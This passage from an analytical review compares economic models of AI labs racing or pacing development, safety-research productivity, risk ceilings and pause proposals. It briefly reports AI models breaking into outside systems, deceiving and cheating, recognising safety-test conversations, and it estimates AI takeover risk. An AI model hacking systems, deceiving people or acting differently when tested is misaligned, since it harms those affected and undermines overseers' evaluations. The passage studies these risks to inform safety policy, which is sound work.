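Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races for that long gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can react. In the example, with a discount rate of 15% a year, the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 5.5% a year if the lag is at most about a year. At a hazard of 5.1%, the longest workable lag is less than two and a half months. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden by reporting it before deployment.

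The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also cared about the damage to everyone else. But the model has only two firms, and they cannot speed up safety research themselves. A third developer with little to lose could break an arrangement that suits the other two.

### One developer's restraint and a common rule

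Gan models three AI labs to estimate how much difference a binding rule for all of them would make. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

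Each lab asks whether one more month of delay is worth the cost. It accepts the month only if this lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the chance of winning, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule the requirement is only *r*.

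A racing lab needs a larger drop in hazard to justify delay, for two reasons. First, it counts only its own loss from the hazard it creates, which is a third of the industry's loss, and this turns *r* into *Nr*. Second, delaying alone lowers its chance at the prize, which adds the second term. If all labs delay together, their chances don't change. With Gan's numbers, a month of delay has to lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083 before a racing lab accepts it, but only by 0.0025 under a common rule.

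| Situation | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, and speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which is based on judgement. Gan then set the strength of the competition so that three labs would choose exactly that pace. If those starting numbers are right, the other rows show how the result changes when the competition or the rules change. The lowest risk would require a near halt, with 0.06% of computing power going to capability research instead of 50%.

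One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. Its rivals barely react to a small slowdown and only partly match a large one. Safety requirements also lose some of their effect without a speed limit. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, whereas the same safety work combined with a common pace would bring it to about 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers controls and audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

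The model also supports openness. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry. Each lab would then have the same reason to go slowly as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that labs actually publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Foreign access is a serious problem for the argument, given how much followers already learn from the leaders.

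### Why the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals raises the risk. In their model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react afterwards, so it uses that knowledge only to decide how much risk it needs to take. Fudenberg and Koh find that knowing more makes restraint easier, because firms in their model keep watching each other and can speed up if a rival stops holding back, and this threat discourages rivals from doing so. Their model fits AI companies better, since these release models every few months and can change course in between. Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit the final weeks before a decisive breakthrough, when a rival would have no time to respond.

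In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs don't race unconditionally if the danger is great, but in Gan's model three labs keep racing even at a 75% risk of catastrophe. One reason is that Gan's labs commit to a constant research share and cannot reward a rival for slowing down. Another is that every lab in Gan's model adds to the danger, so a lab that slows down removes only its own part. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most capable AI model creates danger, so a leader that slows down at the right moment can remove all of it, at least until its rival catches up. The incidents of 2026 are closer to Gan's assumption, since AI models from four companies broke into outside systems.

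Qi treats longer development as purely good for safety, because a more finished model does less harm. Gan, like Fudenberg and Koh, treats development itself as dangerous, because it makes models more capable. Both views can apply to the same company. If it spends three more months testing and repairing a finished model, the model becomes safer, but if it spends them on more training, it may produce a stronger model with new dangers.

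Whether a single careful developer should hurry depends mostly on whether its release would prevent harm from the rival's model. Under the waiting rule, which is based on the assumption that it would, the developer should release immediately when a much more careless rival is close behind. In Gan's model, every lab's hazard adds to the total risk regardless of who arrives first, so a lab that hurries has a better chance at the prize and profits sooner, but increases the danger for everyone.

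## How much extra time would much more capable models need?

Whether waiting helps depends on how quickly safety work reduces the danger, and nobody has measured this for models much stronger than today's. Estimates of the extra time needed range from a year or two to many years, and some people oppose building such models at all. These views differ partly because people have different standards of safety.

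### How safe is safe enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, provided developers spend the time on alignment. He believes they could use it well because they finally have models worth studying. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares alignment research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to use the time to improve day-to-day operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

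In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project on 1 December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that reducing them that far would take "many years of slowdown". He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts his optimistic view without arguing for it.

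The two estimates conflict less than the difference in time suggests. Cutting the risk from 50% to 10% would be a large reduction, but the remaining risk would not be very small, so Amodei could be right about the first year or two and Lifland about the years after that.

| Author and date | Standard of safety | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | A greatly reduced risk of something going seriously wrong | An extra year or two |
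| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | About a 40% risk of AI takeover instead of 75% | Up to about a year, the most the US could afford alone |
| Lifland, December 2026 | A very small risk | Many years |
| Carlsmith, 2026 | Another year of waiting would no longer lower total risk | At least a few years, possibly much longer |

Carlsmith weighs the benefit of each further year of waiting against the other dangers people face in the meantime, rather than setting a fixed level of safety. He puts the average person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year and the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if a safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to achieve that annually for years, though maybe not for decades.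 He warns against demanding a formal proof of safety before development continues, because the other dangers remain during the wait.

Others want development to stop and give no date for resuming it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes statements that two of them made in August 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders called on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. In *Being Against Handoverism*, from December, Mowshowitz writes that the only acceptable plan he knows of that doesn't end with AI in charge is not to build superintelligent AI.

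Dean Ball, the policy analyst, thinks things will probably go extremely well "with even moderate prudence". Zvi replies that Ball expects superintelligence to be less powerful than Zvi does, and concedes that modest prudence would help a lot if Ball is right about that. So they disagree mainly about what future models will be able to do, and better data on safety research would not settle that disagreement.

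### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described four ways for the US government to slow its own companies down.

| Proposal | Example |
|---|---|
| A temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may use a model for AI research only nine months after its training ends |
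| A limit on risk | Each company may cause at most a 1% existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors |

The second proposal is complicated by the fact that safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. The group would therefore make companies publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then pay for the work and share the benefit with every competitor.

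In August the group thought a limit on risk was the best system in principle, because it would reward companies for anything that reduces risk, including using safer but more expensive designs. But the group also recognized that companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates. By December, Lifland wrote that the group preferred limits on computing power for AI research, at least for now.

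To illustrate the limit on risk, the AI Futures Project used a period that begins with the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a company would rather fire all its software engineers than give it up. The group members' median estimates for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. The period ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the example, the period lasts 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation lowers that chance to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. The group translates this into an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three frontier companies.

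These figures imply a length of time. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or about 0.51. Three companies at 1% a month add 0.03 each month, so they reach 0.51 after

0.51 / 0.03 ≈ 17 months.

That is about as long as the period lasts at full speed, so the example doesn't allow for a slowdown. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the average would have to be 0.57% a month per company to keep the total at 40%. At 1% a month per company, the total over 30 months would be 59%. The group says it is highly uncertain about all these numbers and gives them only as an example. They can't be used to estimate how long safety work takes.

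The group itself calls this limit enormously high. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

### Gan's calculation

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) turns the example into a model with an explicit value for how productive safety research is. In the model, a regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development will take at most a year longer than at full speed. The AI company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capabilities research and safety research. What it learns from safety research lowers the hazard of every later AI model by the same proportion.

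The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety research, merely using the strongest model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe after 11 days on average. That hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved 5.8 times to reach the ceiling (2^5.8 is roughly 57).

At full speed, the company spends 5% of its computing power on safety, and each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If it spent everything on safety, it would use 20 times as much computing power but learn only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of the usual progress needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half brings diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and the necessary time is

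5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months.

The regulator has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. But 17 months is only a minimum, because a company that spends everything on safety never builds the stronger model.

Gan therefore proposes that the company keep its model at the level of the Automated Coder for the first 12 months and spend all its computing power on safety. By the end of that year, the company has four times as many chips, or the equivalent in better ones. It can then repeat the original 18 months of development with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and spend the other 87.5% on safety.

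With this plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% estimate is based on safety research being about 30% less productive than Gan assumes. If it is as productive as Gan assumes, the probability is 2%.

Customers get none of the company's services for 30 months. They lose all of the services' value over the first two years but only 13% over five years, because the services are worth far more later, when models are better and chips more plentiful. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does, but a real company with no customers for 30 months would need someone else to pay for its chips.

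### How the answer changes with productivity

The minimum time is inversely proportional to the productivity of safety research. In the table, 1 stands for the productivity that Gan assumes.

| Productivity | Minimum time with everything spent on safety | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69 months | No |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.6 | 29 months | Unknown |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Yes, and customers lose 13% of five-year value |
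| 1 | 17 months | Yes, and customers lose 4.1% |
| 2 | 9 months | Yes, and customers lose 4.1% or less |

A regulator has to plan for the lowest productivity it can't rule out, so better evidence would directly reduce how much value customers lose. If the regulator could rule out productivity below 1, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of pure safety research. After that, the company would use 21% of its computing power for capabilities, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years, and the risk would be 8% because this plan has no safety margin.

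Gan also considers a rule under which a company slows down only when it would otherwise exceed the ceiling. The delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. The same model could therefore produce both Amodei's year or two and Lifland's many years, because nobody knows the actual productivity.

The minimum time also depends on the standard of safety. With Gan's productivity, each tenfold cut in the risk ceiling adds about 10 months. Even with every chip used for safety work, a ceiling of 0.1% a month would take at least 34 months to reach, and one in a million a month would take at least 63. Even these times assume that the last halving of risk is as easy as the first, although researchers usually solve the easier problems first.

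If AI is less dangerous than the example assumes and the ceiling stays the same, the minimum time is shorter. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the minimum would fall from 17 months to about six. In Gan's own version, the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, so the minimum stays at 17 months.

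### Why Gan's result is not independent support

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75%, the 40%, the three companies and the year of permitted delay from the AI Futures Project. From these figures, Gan derived the productivity of 8.3% a month by calculating how productive safety research would have to be for a 12-month pause at the start to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Twelve months at 8.3% leave about 36% of the later hazard, which cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% risk.

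Gan then set the ceiling so that keeping to it would cause exactly 12 months of delay at this productivity. Gan's model is therefore built on the assumption that a year is enough. If the AI Futures Project's judgements are wrong, Gan's figures are wrong too, and Gan says the numbers are not estimates. The paper's contribution is a method for calculating the time from a productivity, a ceiling and an initial hazard, which anyone with better values can use.

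The 8.3% figure may also be too high, because Gan attributes the whole reduction in risk to what researchers learn in a year. The AI Futures Project expected its regulation to lower the risk partly through closer monitoring, safer designs and the withdrawal of models caught misbehaving.

### Does research on weaker models carry over?

In Gan's plan, the company spends a year studying a model that can automate programming, then uses what it learns to control one that surpasses every expert. The main version of the calculation assumes that all of this knowledge remains useful. If half of it becomes obsolete along the way, both promises can no longer be kept at the assumed productivity.

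Amodei's comparison with bacteria may also apply to future models. If the models of 2023 could teach researchers little about those of 2026, today's models may teach them little about superhuman ones. He would probably answer that current models already deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study this behaviour directly. That helps with the kinds of failure that exist today, but a stronger model may fail in new ways.

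Evidence from existing models is mixed. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, fixes found on one model mostly worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and Claude Sonnet 5 found fixes for the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Testing methods have become outdated much faster, since Opus 4.6 recognised AISI's test conversations far more often than Opus 4.5 had less than three months earlier. Both comparisons involve much smaller increases in capability than the one in Gan's plan.

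Developers could better measure how quickly safety knowledge becomes obsolete by applying last year's alignment methods unchanged to each new model and recording how much of the original improvement remains. After several generations, they could estimate the rate, at least for failures they know how to test for.

### Is it better to slow down early or late?

The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development late, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI helps researchers achieve more each month. It sees a drawback in fixed shares of computing power, because most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still relatively weak.

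In the simplest version of Gan's model, early months are worth more. The value of a one-month pause is

*share of later hazard removed by a month of research* × *hazard still ahead* − *hazard of standing still for a month*.

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As models improve, less future hazard remains to be reduced, and keeping the current model in use becomes more dangerous. After about 16 of the 18 months, a pause at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good.

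Gan then assumes that, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the earlier knowledge becomes obsolete. The table shows the best time to begin a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capabilities research to safety.

| Productivity of safety research | Knowledge that remains useful | Best start | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | Immediately | 15% |
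| Triples | All | Immediately | 15% |
| Constant | Half | After 2 months | 31% |
| Triples | Half | After 9 months | 27% |

Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only if both changes apply. Even then, starting the pause after nine months instead of immediately lowers the risk by three percentage points, while losing half the knowledge raises it by 12 to 16. In this model, whether research carries over therefore matters much more than when the pause begins.

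A late pause is also easier to mistime. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, when models make half of their total capability gains. A government that hesitated for a few weeks could lose most of the benefit of pausing. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about waiting for the Automated Coder. By the time everyone agrees that it exists, more dangerous models may exist too, or the government may have changed its mind. The project's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply today, but all want to try a moderate slowdown now so that companies and officials gain practice.

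In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress take a more cautious position. They recommend preparing now with measures that do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, and slowing down later if it proves serious. This avoids an unnecessary delay but loses the early months of safety research that are most valuable in Gan's simplest version.

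Extra time has little value unless people use it well. When safety research achieves nothing in Gan's model, minimum shares of computing power raise the risk by 5 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. Restricting AI research to older models raises it by 17 points, since most of that delay comes late. An early pause still lowers the risk by about 5 points, because the company collects more chips while it waits and then passes through the dangerous levels faster. Gan notes that this holds only if faster progress does not create extra danger. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused during an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

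### How much time could policy gain?

The measures now under discussion would add much less time than even the lowest of these estimates. Lifland calculated that Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout.

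The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly higher. All these numbers are medians from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, with wide uncertainty. But Amodei's speed limit would not by itself provide the extra year he asked for in September unless the responsible agency extended the wait considerably.

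The AI Futures Project estimates that the US, acting alone, could gain at most about a year before China caught up. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. According to Semafor's *View*, in the group's *AI 2040: Plan A* the US and China agree to pause frontier development for a couple of years. Lifland wants the US to stop AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail and China is determined to race. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

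Carlsmith doubts that countries could keep up a halt for decades. New leaders might withdraw, more and more groups would be able to build dangerous models, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect research on algorithms. He prefers requiring developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability. The length of each wait would then depend on how hard that level turned out to be, so nobody would have to choose the total number of years in advance.
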